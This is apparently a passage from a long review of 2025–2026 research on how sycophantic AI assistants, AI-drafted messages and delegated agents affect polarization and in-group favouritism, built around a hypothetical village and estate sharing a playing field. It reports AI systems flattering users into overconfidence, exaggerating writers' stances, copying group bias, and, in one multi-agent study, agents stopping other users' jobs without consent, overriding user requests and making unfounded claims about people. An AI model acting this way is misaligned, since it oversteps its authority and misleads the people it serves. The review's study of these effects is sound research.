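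Choices can also move closer together without people becoming kinder. Across all 30 tasks, the two groups moved towards each other by almost the same amount. If the same happened in the giving task, stingy people sent more and generous people sent less, so the average recipient gained very little.

### How a careful reasoner can become too sure

An assistant can make the villager more certain even if she reasons correctly from what it tells her. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show this mathematically in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* for someone who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability.

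Suppose that the villager wants to know whether the estate's families keep their agreements, and starts out undecided. If the families are unreliable, three out of four stories about their past agreements will involve a broken one. If they are reliable, only one in four will. Each broken agreement therefore triples the odds that they are unreliable, and each kept agreement divides the odds by three:

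new odds = old odds × 3^(broken − kept).

An unbiased assistant would take its stories from what actually happened, and she would get closer to the truth as she heard more of them. But if she mentions a hunch that the families are unreliable, the assistant might choose eight stories to match, six about broken agreements and two about kept ones. That is the mixture she would expect if her hunch were right. Her odds that the families are unreliable go from even to 81 to 1, so she is now almost 99 percent sure. A neighbour who also started out undecided but mentioned the opposite hunch would become almost 99 percent sure that the families are reliable.

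The average of their two beliefs is still 50 percent. Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this result. If people are more likely to voice hypotheses they find more probable, and the assistant supplies examples that fit, the population's average belief stays the same while each person grows more certain of their own guess. As a group they learn nothing about the estate, but their beliefs end up further apart.

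The villager's only mistake is to treat the assistant's stories as a fair sample, and the participants who saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased made much the same mistake. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to users who become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations.

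Batista and Griffiths tested their argument by asking 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and said how likely it was to be right, and a chatbot then showed them another sequence. If someone guessed "goes up by two", the chatbot could confirm the guess with 8, 10, 12 or challenge it with 2, 8, 14.

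| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Challenged the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirmed the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Followed its standard behaviour (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The standard chatbot, which was not instructed to agree, did about as badly as one instructed to confirm every guess. Dropout was higher in the group that saw random numbers (16 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent in the confirming group), but not by enough to explain a difference of more than 60 points. The difference in discovery between the challenging and confirming chatbots was not statistically significant.

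Differences between the studies may explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found, in contrast, that a standard chatbot made people more accurate. Their participants had a full description of the problem and could use the chatbot to think it through, while participants in the number game could learn only from the examples the chatbot chose. Batista and Griffiths also compared the chatbot with a source of unbiased examples, and had no group that worked unaided. In the villager's dispute, an assistant could help her understand the council's rules on shared pitches, which she can read for herself, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could read the problem. If she relied on it for stories about how the estate's families behave, she would be in the same position as the participants in the number game.

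### Effects over time

All these experiments measured effects within a single sitting, but people use assistants for months. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied what happens over time in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. The finding concerns human interaction in general, but meeting people from another group usually takes more effort than seeing friends. If the villager came to find even her neighbours tiring, she might be less inclined to sit down with a family from the estate.

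The single-sitting experiments can't show whether small influences on opinion build up across conversations, as they do in the simple formula for mirroring, or fade between them. During the dispute about a playing field, the villager might raise the subject every day, which would give those influences little time to fade.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the four main sets of experiments.

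| Study | Comparison for the agreeing chatbot | Topic | Outcome | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot or reply that disapproved | Personal quarrels | Judgements and intentions | One reply, or eight turns |
| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets, and a chatbot that disagreed | Political issues | Attitudes and certainty | A short conversation |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | 30 economic and social decisions | Choices, mostly for money | About three minutes per decision |
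| Batista and Griffiths | Random or challenging examples | A number puzzle | Correct answers and confidence | Three rounds |

The choice of comparison can make an effect look much larger. If Rathje and colleagues had compared only the validating and challenging chatbots, they would have found a difference of almost 5 points in extremity, nearly half of it because the challenging chatbot made people more moderate. Cheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison. The proportion may differ in personal quarrels, but some of the 10 percent drop in willingness to make amends that they found is probably due to people feeling contrite after a chatbot criticized them.

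The results for standard chatbots are fairly good news about ordinary use. These chatbots did not make people significantly more extreme on gun control, and they moderated people's choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks. The good news applies less clearly to personal quarrels, because the approving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did at the time. People who asked one of those models about a quarrel could well have been treated as the participants were.

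Even chatbots instructed to be sycophantic had different effects, making people more extreme about politics but not about money. This may be because people had less left to learn about politics. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control many times, so a chatbot that repeats one side tells them little new about the other. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had only just seen the problem they were discussing. Those who had misunderstood it at first seemed to benefit more from the standard chatbot. It narrowed the gap between them by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for everyone else, but this difference was not statistically significant.

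The other likely reason is pride. Dividing $1,000 between savings and shares doesn't test anyone's character, but someone who asks whether they wronged their sister has a strong interest in the answer. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is involved. The villager's dispute involves both, because she has given years to the field and is asking whether she is being selfish.

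Finally, the experiments required different kinds of commitment. Participants gave up nothing by moving a slider on a questionnaire about gun control, and the messages in the imagined disputes had no real recipient, but sending a stranger $2 meant giving up money. People may express harder views after talking to an agreeing assistant without acting on them, but none of these experiments measured both an attitude and a costly choice about the same subject, so they can't show how often that happens.

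### Do users want more agreement?

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use the approving chatbot again. Rathje and colleagues also found that people chose agreeing chatbots over ones that challenged them.

Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found a slight preference for the standard chatbot over a more sycophantic one. On a five-point scale, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later task, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Their answers about the later task could have consequences, because the researchers acted on those of a randomly chosen 1 percent of participants.

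These results are compatible because the other researchers offered people a choice between agreement and contradiction, while Conlon and Schwardmann offered a choice between agreement and more agreement. People may like an assistant that mostly takes their side but find it tiresome or unhelpful if it always does. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies have found roughly the level of agreement users like. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models, and every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. Models released since 2024 showed no significant increase in this tendency.

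On this reading, competition for users would keep assistants about as agreeable as they are now. Companies would have little reason to make them more agreeable, but a company whose assistant often told people they were wrong would lose users. The villager might find a gushing assistant irritating, but she might also cancel her subscription to one that kept taking the estate's side.

### Treatment of outsiders

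None of these experiments measured how people treat members of an out-group. Batista and Griffiths studied beliefs about numbers. Rathje and colleagues measured opinions on policies, and someone can take a more extreme view on gun control without becoming less willing to help a person who disagrees. In Conlon and Schwardmann's giving task, the recipient was a random participant with no group label, so the results can't show whether the chatbot changed the gap between giving to insiders and giving to outsiders.

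The quarrels studied by Cheng and colleagues were between individuals, and many were with relatives, housemates or friends, though Conlon and Schwardmann describe the work as evidence about "inter-group conflict". Most of us would count such people as insiders. An assistant that makes someone less willing to apologise to a sister makes them less considerate towards their own side. In the notation used here, that looks more like a fall in *a* than a fall in *b*, and by itself it would narrow the gap between the two. If the villager fell out with a neighbour over who should mow the pitch, an agreeing assistant might weaken her loyalty to the village.

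The effect could be different when she asks on behalf of her group. An assistant that approves of her stand against the estate also approves of her neighbours' stand, and the people it leaves out of the conversation are outsiders. The experiments on quarrels give some reason to expect that she would become surer of the village's case and less willing to make concessions. To test this, people would need to discuss a real dispute between groups with an assistant and then make choices that affect both sides. The game with four pools would show whether they had become more devoted to their own group, more hostile to the other, or more selfish.

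## When the assistant drafts messages to other people

Advice affects the estate only if it changes what the villager thinks or does, but a draft reaches other people directly. Suppose an assistant writes her messages to the council, her neighbours and the estate, while her view of the playing field and the weights she gives to insiders and outsiders (a and b) stay the same. Readers may still see a firmer opinion, a friendlier tone or more messages than she would have produced alone. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found all three changes. Whether the drafts also drove people apart depended largely on the instructions used to produce them.

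### Firmer opinions in friendlier words

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues such as immigration and climate policy. For each issue, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT used the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or finished text to produce another paragraph, which the writer could edit. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

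With AI help, writers came across as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry. In terms of the mirroring formula, the message is more extreme than the writer's view, which hasn't changed. A fairly moderate villager could seem to the estate a more determined opponent than she is, even though her letter was polite.

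Writers did little to stop the AI from making their politics seem more extreme, although most disliked the idea. They edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred them to their own in 63 percent of cases. Warning writers about the exaggeration made no reliable difference, and neither did telling the model to preserve their stance. The researchers had more success when they generated several drafts and used a trained model to pick the one likely to distort the stance least. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 to 3.4 points, but writers then preferred the AI text 49 percent of the time instead of 59 percent. The less extreme drafts also seemed less confident and less clear, and writers liked both qualities.

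The firmer tone did not put readers off. In a follow-up experiment, readers could send a paragraph's writer up to 20p, which the researchers said they would triple, and the writer could decide how much to return. Readers sent 1.56p more to writers who had used AI. In another experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions about 1.4 points further towards the writer's position than unassisted ones did. However, these readers had no dispute with the writers, whereas an estate resident reading a polished case for the village has something to lose by accepting it.

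### Discussion groups that people could leave

A dispute usually involves many messages, and people can stop talking to those who disagree with them. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, tested whether AI drafting affects whom people choose to talk to. They placed 557 people in 60 online sessions of 6 to 15. Each session began with groups of two to four discussing a political topic on which the participants disagreed, such as immigration or military spending. After each three-minute round, everyone could stay, join another group or start a new one. Each session had four rounds.

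The researchers randomly assigned 20 sessions to each of three conditions. In the first, participants had no help. In the second, called individual assistance, GPT-4o suggested messages based on the participant's own stance. In the third, called relational assistance, its suggestions also reflected the other group members' stances and were aimed at building understanding. Participants with either kind of help could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

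For someone who opposed stricter immigration rules, individual assistance suggested a message complaining of "fear-driven narratives". When the same person was in a group that mostly disagreed, relational assistance suggested saying that children's safety was important but that supporting migrants could enrich the community. When the group was like-minded, relational assistance made suggestions closer to those of individual assistance.

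The main outcome was stance assortativity, which measures how much like-minded people cluster together. The researchers recorded each participant's stance on a scale from −3 (total disagreement with a statement) to +3 (total agreement), then calculated the correlation between the stances of people who shared a group. The correlation is 1 if everyone in each group holds exactly the same opinion, and negative if people mostly share groups with those who disagree with them.

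For example, suppose four people at +2 and four at −2 form two groups of four. If each side forms its own group, assortativity is 1. If each group has three people from one side and one from the other, assortativity is 0, because there are as many opposed pairs as like-minded ones. If each group has two people from each side, it is −0.33.

Under relational assistance, assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 between the first round and the final choice of groups. This trend differed significantly from the trend without help (p = 0.004), meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference this large. Individual assistance made no significant difference (p = 0.608). The table shows the estimated changes per round, with distances in points on the stance scale.

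| Outcome | Change without help | Extra change with individual assistance | Extra change with relational assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance assortativity | +0.017 | −0.010 (p = 0.608) | −0.056 (p = 0.004) |
| Stance distance between groups | +0.108 | +0.184 (p = 0.004) | −0.060 (p = 0.350) |
| Stance distance within groups | −0.029 | −0.047 (p = 0.206) | +0.068 (p = 0.070) |
| Number of conversation partners | +0.358 | +0.185 (p = 0.028) | −0.031 (p = 0.712) |

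The paper's original abstract claims that people with individual assistance "show greater stance-based clustering". The assortativity result doesn't support a claim that strong, since the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.20 lower to 0.12 higher over the whole session, so individual assistance might still have had a moderate effect in either direction. A later version reports that only relational assistance significantly reduced segregation.

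The distance between groups grew faster with individual assistance, which gives the abstract's claim some support. But that distance can grow without a rise in assortativity. Suppose the eight people start in the two groups split three to one, whose average stances are +1 and −1. Two people at +2 then stay behind as a pair while everyone else gathers in a group of six. The distance between the groups' average stances grows from 2 to about 2.7, but assortativity falls slightly, from 0 to −0.07, because most people are now in a large mixed group. Similarly, Huq and colleagues saw that people tended to gather in one large group while a few drifted away, most noticeably with individual assistance.

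### How suggestions might change who talks to whom

Only 6.4 percent of participants changed their stance at any point, so the suggestions didn't work by converting people. Participants switched groups about equally often in all three conditions, but the conditions differed in which groups they switched to.

Participants relied heavily on the drafts. AI wrote 45.1 percent of the messages with individual assistance and 37.0 percent with relational assistance, and people left 96.3 percent of the suggestions they used unchanged. Individual assistance raised the number of messages by up to 37.9 percent and relational assistance by up to 20.0 percent, although people with either kind of help wrote about a quarter fewer messages themselves. Between a fifth and a quarter of participants never sent a suggestion, while those who relied on AI most also sent the most messages, so a few heavy users could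 influence the tone of a whole group's conversation.

Relational assistance mainly affected that tone. On an automated scale from −1 to 1, the average positivity of messages rose from 0.113 without help to 0.249 with it. Even the messages people wrote themselves became more positive, so some of the warmth may have spread from the assisted messages. Without help, people were less positive when their group's opinions were further from their own, but relational assistance nearly eliminated this decline.

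Huq and colleagues propose that volume and tone together explain the change in groups. In their analysis of whole sessions, more messages predicted more clustering, but less so when the messages were positive. Once they controlled for volume and tone, neither kind of assistance had a significant effect on assortativity. On this account, individual assistance mostly gave people more to read, while relational assistance made it easier to stay with people who disagreed.

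This explanation is plausible but less secure than the main result. The researchers randomly assigned the assistance but not the volume or tone of the messages, so something else about the conversations could have affected both the tone and people's choices. Their analysis of individual groups also fits the explanation less well. Its estimates imply that, at an average volume of messages, a more positive tone led to slightly less diverse groups in the next round. A more positive tone predicted greater diversity only in groups that exchanged many more messages than average.

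Another 154 people, in 20 additional sessions, saw a constant on-screen instruction to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and use a cooperative tone, but received no drafts. Their messages became a little more positive, but assortativity hardly changed. In a fast conversation, good intentions may not be enough without a draft that makes them easier to act on. These sessions were added later, so this comparison is weaker than the one between the original three conditions.

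### What the instructions contributed

The instructions for individual assistance required GPT-4o to reinforce the participant's stance "even if it is divisive" and to avoid seeking compromise. The instructions for relational assistance required a cooperative, non-confrontational tone. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from knowing what the other people thought and how much came from the instructions about tone. An ordinary assistant, asked only to help the villager reply, might produce results somewhere between those of the two conditions.

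The sessions were also short, the participants were strangers, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Participants could freely leave a conversation they disliked. The village and the estate can't leave each other so easily, because they share a field, a council and probably a school. A friendlier exchange might affect whether the two sides keep negotiating, but this experiment didn't measure agreements or how people treated outsiders.

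An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, *Relational AI* (Claggett, Kraut and Shirado, 2025), did measure cooperation. In it, 482 people chatted with a partner who either shared their views (an insider) or held different ones (an outsider). Some received "personalized" suggestions that matched their views and style. Others received "relational" suggestions, whose style depended on whether the partner was an insider or an outsider. The pairs then played a prisoner's dilemma. Personalized suggestions widened the gap between cooperation with insiders and with outsiders, while relational suggestions raised cooperation with outsiders to the same level as with insiders.

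This comes closer than any of the studies of advice to showing an assistant amplifying in-group favouritism. It also shows that the wording of a conversation can affect a choice made after the conversation ends. But the gap may be larger than the difference in individual behaviour, because the outcome was whether both partners cooperated, according to the slides in Shirado (2025), *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*. If 80 percent of people cooperated with insiders and 70 percent with outsiders, and partners chose independently, both would cooperate in 64 percent of insider pairs and 49 percent of outsider pairs. A 10-point difference between individuals would then appear as a 15-point difference between pairs.

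Shirado sums up relational assistance as changing how people say things rather than what they say. This is easier to accept when the assistant changes a greeting than in the immigration example, where the suggestion added a concession about children's safety that the participant might not have chosen to make. If the villager's assistant conceded that the estate needs Saturday mornings to keep the conversation pleasant, it would change her negotiating position, not only her tone.

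### Arguments in public

Online arguments outside the laboratory may show the same combination of firmer positions and milder language. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 6.9 million posts and comments on Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. After the launch, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative. The average shift was enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30 percent of that side. But comments became less toxic and hostile.

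Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to move towards the position of the post they answered. This made users more partisan when they replied to their own side and more accommodating when they replied to the other side, but the increase in partisanship was the stronger effect. The villager's assistant might write a rousing reply to a neighbour and a conciliatory one to the estate, without her noticing that she had taken two positions.

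The researchers couldn't observe who used AI, so they inferred it from the text, labelling as AI-assisted the 30 percent of comments that their detector rated least human. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent chance of being human, even though three of the four periods came before ChatGPT existed, so people must have written many of the comments labelled AI-assisted. Language also became more civil in comments labelled as human, which could mean that politeness spread or that something other than ChatGPT caused the change. The estimate of the overall shift in partisanship doesn't depend on the detector, but it does require the previous year to be a fair comparison for a period that included the American midterm elections.

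Experiments in which people ask for a more constructive message give clearer evidence about tone. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2024), 103 people in India and the United States replied to Islamophobic or homophobic threads, and some could ask an AI model to rewrite their comments constructively. The rewritten comments were more positive and less toxic. When other participants picked the more constructive comment from a pair, they were about three times as likely to choose one written with AI help. Most rewrites kept the writer's meaning, but the model sometimes misrepresented people's views, especially when those views weren't outright polarizing. Some writers also edited its suggestions to make them more negative again.

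The recipient of a message can benefit too. BYU, an American university, describes an experiment its researchers helped run, in which the older model GPT-3 suggested politer ways to phrase messages to an opponent on gun regulation. The conversations improved, particularly for the person whose partner had the assistant, but people's views on the issue did not change. Rewording a message can therefore make a disagreement, such as one over who gets Saturday mornings, easier to bear without settling it.

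## When assistants make decisions and deals for their users

The villager can read a draft before she sends it. She has less control over a delegated agent, an AI system that makes decisions or negotiates for one user, because she may see only the outcome. If her assistant settled the timetable with the estate's assistant, her partiality could have much more effect even if it grew no stronger. But the two assistants might also reach agreements that the villagers and the estate's families could not easily make themselves, and some would leave both sides better off.

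### How the same partiality can do more

Part of the extra effect comes from how often an assistant can act. The villager might argue about the timetable once a year, but her assistant could contest every cancelled match and free evening. Each success would take a little from the estate and give it to the village.

Delegation may also remove some of the hesitation people feel about harming outsiders. Aaldering and colleagues found that kinder people gave less to their own team when their gifts took money from the other team, but those people knew about the harm when they decided. The villager's assistant would have the name of the estate team that lost its slot, but she might hear only that the village under-tens had a pitch. She wouldn't have to face the other team's parents either. In Greene's typhoon experiment, people felt less obliged to help when they were farther from the victims.

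People also hedge by splitting their money between uses. In *Parochial Versus Universal Cooperation*, Aaldering and Böhm introduced the Intergroup Parochial and Universal Cooperation game, in which players can keep their money or put it into any of three pools, and tested it with American Democrats and Republicans. On average, the 62 players in their first experiment put about 3.3 of their 10 units into helping everyone, 2.5 into helping only insiders and 1.2 into the harmful pool, and kept the other 3. An assistant that simply maximised V would instead put all ten units to whichever use was worth most to its user, because each unit put to the same use is worth as much as the one before.

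For someone who values insiders as much as themselves (a = 1), that is the pool for everyone if b is above 0.25, and the insiders' pool if b is between 0 and 0.25. Users with b = 0.2 and b = 0.3 have nearly the same values, but the first user's assistant would give outsiders nothing and the second's would give them as much as it could. Delegation could therefore make a fairly generous person favor insiders much more or much less than they would on their own. An assistant that copied how its user usually divides things would cause neither change. These are only possible effects, and to measure the actual effect, researchers would have to compare people's own decisions with those of their assistants.

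### Eight loyal assistants

Suppose four villagers and four estate residents each give an assistant 10 units to place in this game. All eight users value their fellow insiders as much as themselves and give no weight to outsiders (a = 1, b = 0). The assistants within each group all choose the same pool.

Under the payoffs given earlier, each person gets 20 if both groups help only insiders and 32 if both help everyone. If the village helps only insiders while the estate helps everyone, each villager gets 36 (20 from the village's pool and 16 from the estate's contributions), and each resident gets 16 from the estate's contributions. The table lists each villager's payoff first and each resident's second.

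| | Estate helps everyone | Estate helps only insiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Village helps everyone** | 32, 32 | 16, 36 |
| **Village helps only insiders** | 36, 16 | 20, 20 |

Whatever the estate does, each villager gets 4 more if the village helps only insiders (36 instead of 32, or 20 instead of 16), while each estate resident gets 16 less. The estate's assistants face the same choice, so both groups help only insiders and everyone ends up with 20 instead of 32. This is a prisoner's dilemma between groups, in which every assistant does the best it can for its own side and nobody is selfish in the ordinary sense.

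If both groups used the harmful pool, each person would get only 10. Assistants for users with b = 0 would have no reason to prefer either the harmful pool or the harmless one. Even a small positive weight on outsiders would rule out the harmful pool.

The loyal assistants still do about as well as people. If all eight users divided their money like Aaldering and Böhm's Democrats and Republicans, each would end up with slightly less than 20. People help outsiders more than these assistants do, but they also withhold money from their own side and spend some on harm.

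### A deal that pays both sides

Now suppose that each assistant can make a binding offer to put its 10 units into the universal pool if the other seven do the same, and otherwise to help only insiders. Because the offers are binding, nobody can get 36 by accepting the deal and then breaking it. Each insider gets 32 with the deal and 20 without it, so an assistant whose user cares only about insiders should accept. The outsiders gain just as much, even if the insiders don't care about them.

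Even a user somewhat hostile to outsiders should accept the deal. Suppose that without it the village would use the harmful pool while the estate helped only its own residents. Each villager would get 20 and each resident 10. For a villager with a = 1, that outcome is worth 80 + 40b, while the deal is worth 128 + 128b. The deal is better as long as b is above about −0.55, so she would turn it down only if she valued taking one unit from an outsider more than gaining about half a unit for an insider.

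Loyal assistants therefore need not deepen division if they can make deals like this. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result about Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If another outcome is better for every player than such an equilibrium, self-interested players can sustain it with contracts or a mediator. Everyone follows the agreed plan because any departure returns the whole group to the original equilibrium. In the example, the payoff is 20 at the original equilibrium and 32 under the agreed plan. Repeated dealings can have the same effect if the players are likely enough to meet again, and so can reputations if players can also see how their partners' earlier partners behaved.

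Tewolde and colleagues tested these arrangements on six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| New partners each round, with longer records that include partners' partners | 23 |
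| New partners each round, with shorter records | 32 |
| Same partner each round | 59 |
| Mediator | 70 |
| Contract | 80 |

The mediator was a published rule that acted for any player who handed over the decision, and its action depended on how many players had done so. The contracts set payments between players based on what each player did. The agents proposed the rules or contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Reputation worked poorly, partly because the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

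The researchers also simulated a market in which users switch to whichever models earn the most. Without any arrangement to support cooperation, this switching eliminated the more cooperative models. With contracts, mediators or repeated play, it raised cooperation to between 90 and 100 percent. Competition between companies could therefore favour cooperative assistants, if assistants can hold each other to their agreements. But the games had two or three players who each played for themselves, and the experiment did not test deals between groups.

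Rejecting every deal is still an equilibrium in the theorem's setting, so assistants that expect the other side to refuse may keep helping only insiders.

An assistant that can bind its user can do more good than one that can't, but also more damage, because it can use commitments as threats. Suppose the village's assistants commit first to helping only insiders if the estate helps everyone, and to using the harmful pool if it doesn't. Estate residents get 16 each if their assistants give in and 10 if their assistants help only insiders, so giving in is better for them. Each villager then gets 36. Carrying out the threat wouldn't leave the villagers worse off, since the harmful pool gives them the same 20. If both groups made this threat and neither gave in, everyone would get 10.

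### What such deals require

A deal needs enforcement because each side could still gain 4 units per person by breaking it. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, the software carried out the contracts automatically. In the dispute over the playing field, the council could adopt the agreed timetable and take slots away from a side that ignored it.

It also needs trust. The villager has to believe that her assistant understands which hours matter to her, and each side has to believe what the other says about its needs. If the estate's assistant exaggerates how many teams it represents, enforcement will hold both sides to a timetable based on a false number.

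The assistants must also have authority to commit. The villager can promise her own time and money, but not her neighbours' time. Suppose seven of the eight users sign the deal and the eighth, a villager, has an assistant that helps only insiders. Each villager then gets 33 and each resident 28. Everyone is still much better off than at 20, but every user has a reason to let others sign instead. A deal that takes effect only when all eight sign removes this temptation, but lets any one of them block it.

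Finally, the groups must have something to gain from cooperating. The universal pool creates more total value than the insiders' pools. If a Saturday morning on the field is worth the same to both groups, moving it from one to the other creates no value. The assistants would have to find things that the groups value differently. For example, the estate's families might help pay for upkeep in return for weekday evenings that the village seldom uses. Tewolde and colleagues note that payments may not work when someone is emotionally attached to what they would give up, as the villager may be after giving years to this field.

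### One agent each, or one for everybody

Assistants can fail to cooperate even when their users would gladly compromise. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They tested five models in 77 scenarios across four environments, which involved researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers competing to get their fixes into a software release, urgent patients needing appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups ordering food or booking trips together.

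The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, followed by Claude Sonnet 5. The separate agents could send each other messages.

| Environment | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, compared with the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software release | Value of included fixes, compared with the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
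| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Some teams sharing a computing budget stalled as they grew. The proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between four and seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a team can score well even when its agents treat some users unfairly.

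In the group orders and bookings, at least one agent made a change that went against the user's request in 65 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model. Agents also made unfounded claims about people in 58 percent of Opus 5 runs and 53 percent of Sonnet 5 runs. An AI judge identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human judgements. They also did not show that overriding requests or making unfounded claims caused the worse results.

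Timing had a clearer effect. The agent that placed the order nearly always received the user's request, but often completed the order before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in a rerun without this block. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' success rate to 95 percent, above the coordinator's rate. Separate agents can therefore work well, but the remedy differed between environments. Putting one agent in charge of checkout hardly helped with group orders, while a team leader helped considerably with the computing budget.

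These experiments tested coordination, not group loyalty, since each agent served a single user and no user belonged to a rival group. They show that a village and an estate could end up with a bad timetable even if their assistants were not hostile to each other. A council-run coordinator might produce a better one, but the villager would no longer have an agent that worked only for her.

### Do agents take sides themselves?

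A villager who valued both groups equally could still have an assistant that favoured one group if AI agents had group loyalties of their own. Several research teams looked for such loyalties in 2026. The agents in their experiments had no human users, so any favouritism came from the prompts or the models.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed agents in societies of eight, split into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided 10 points between an insider and an outsider, and kept a log of what it and the agents it dealt with had given and received. Chen then tested each agent with further choices. Chen ran the experiments on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, and measured favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's.

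Group names had a large effect only when agents could not keep points for themselves. In that case, if agents had no history, the names alone produced a gap of about 6 points in the typical model that responded to them. When agents could keep points, the gap fell to about 2, and history then mattered more. On 11 of the OpenAI models, the ten rounds of play added roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, which also extended to strangers with the same group name.

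To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones. When the agents in the history had always shared equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When an agent's own group had favoured the other side, agents on all 15 models did the same. The agents were copying what they had seen their group do. People do this too, as the Turkish football fans did after hearing other fans call for equality, but the agents copied their group even when it favoured the other side.

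An individual's reputation could outweigh the group norm. When an insider had been stingy and an outsider generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. These tests hid the group names, and when Chen displayed them, some mid-sized models went back to slightly favouring the insider.

The models also differed in how readily they copied the norm in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, but favoured insiders by 5.6 points after reading an invented history in which each group favoured itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly copied favouritism towards its own group (0.8 points), but did copy generosity towards the other group (3.2 points). The size of the effect also depended on how Chen worded the task, and one rewording eliminated it in some of the older models.

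A villager's assistant could learn a norm in a similar way. If its memory held years of messages in which villagers helped each other but refused the estate, it might treat this as proper, whatever she thought. A record of fair dealing might have the opposite effect.

### Whom agents believe

Group labels can also affect which facts an agent accepts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 openly available models answered questions after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. With no group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time. The rate rose to 16.7 percent when the seven belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when they belonged to another. Calling the groups "Blue" and "Green" was enough to produce both effects.

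The models did worse when one outsider gave the right answer against a wrong majority of insiders, following the majority 21.4 percent of the time. The estate's assistant might therefore struggle to correct a mistake that several villagers' assistants shared. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the bias, however. With it, the models followed wrong insiders 8.1 percent of the time and wrong outsiders 5.6 percent, and neither figure differed significantly from the 6.7 percent without labels.

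Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, came closer to testing how including a user's identity in the prompt affects an agent. They gave agents detailed personas that varied in age, job and interests. Each agent answered a question correctly on its own, then heard two different wrong answers, one from an agent with a similar persona and one from an agent with a dissimilar one. It was more likely to adopt the similar agent's wrong answer, and this bias grew as the gap in similarity between the other two agents widened. Hiding the personas largely removed the bias, and telling agents to judge arguments only on their merits reduced it.

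An assistant with a detailed profile of the villager might likewise give too much credit to agents whose users resemble her. But the personas that Lei and colleagues used described the agents themselves, not people the agents were serving. The three models they tested, including GPT-4o, are also now old.

### When labels split a group

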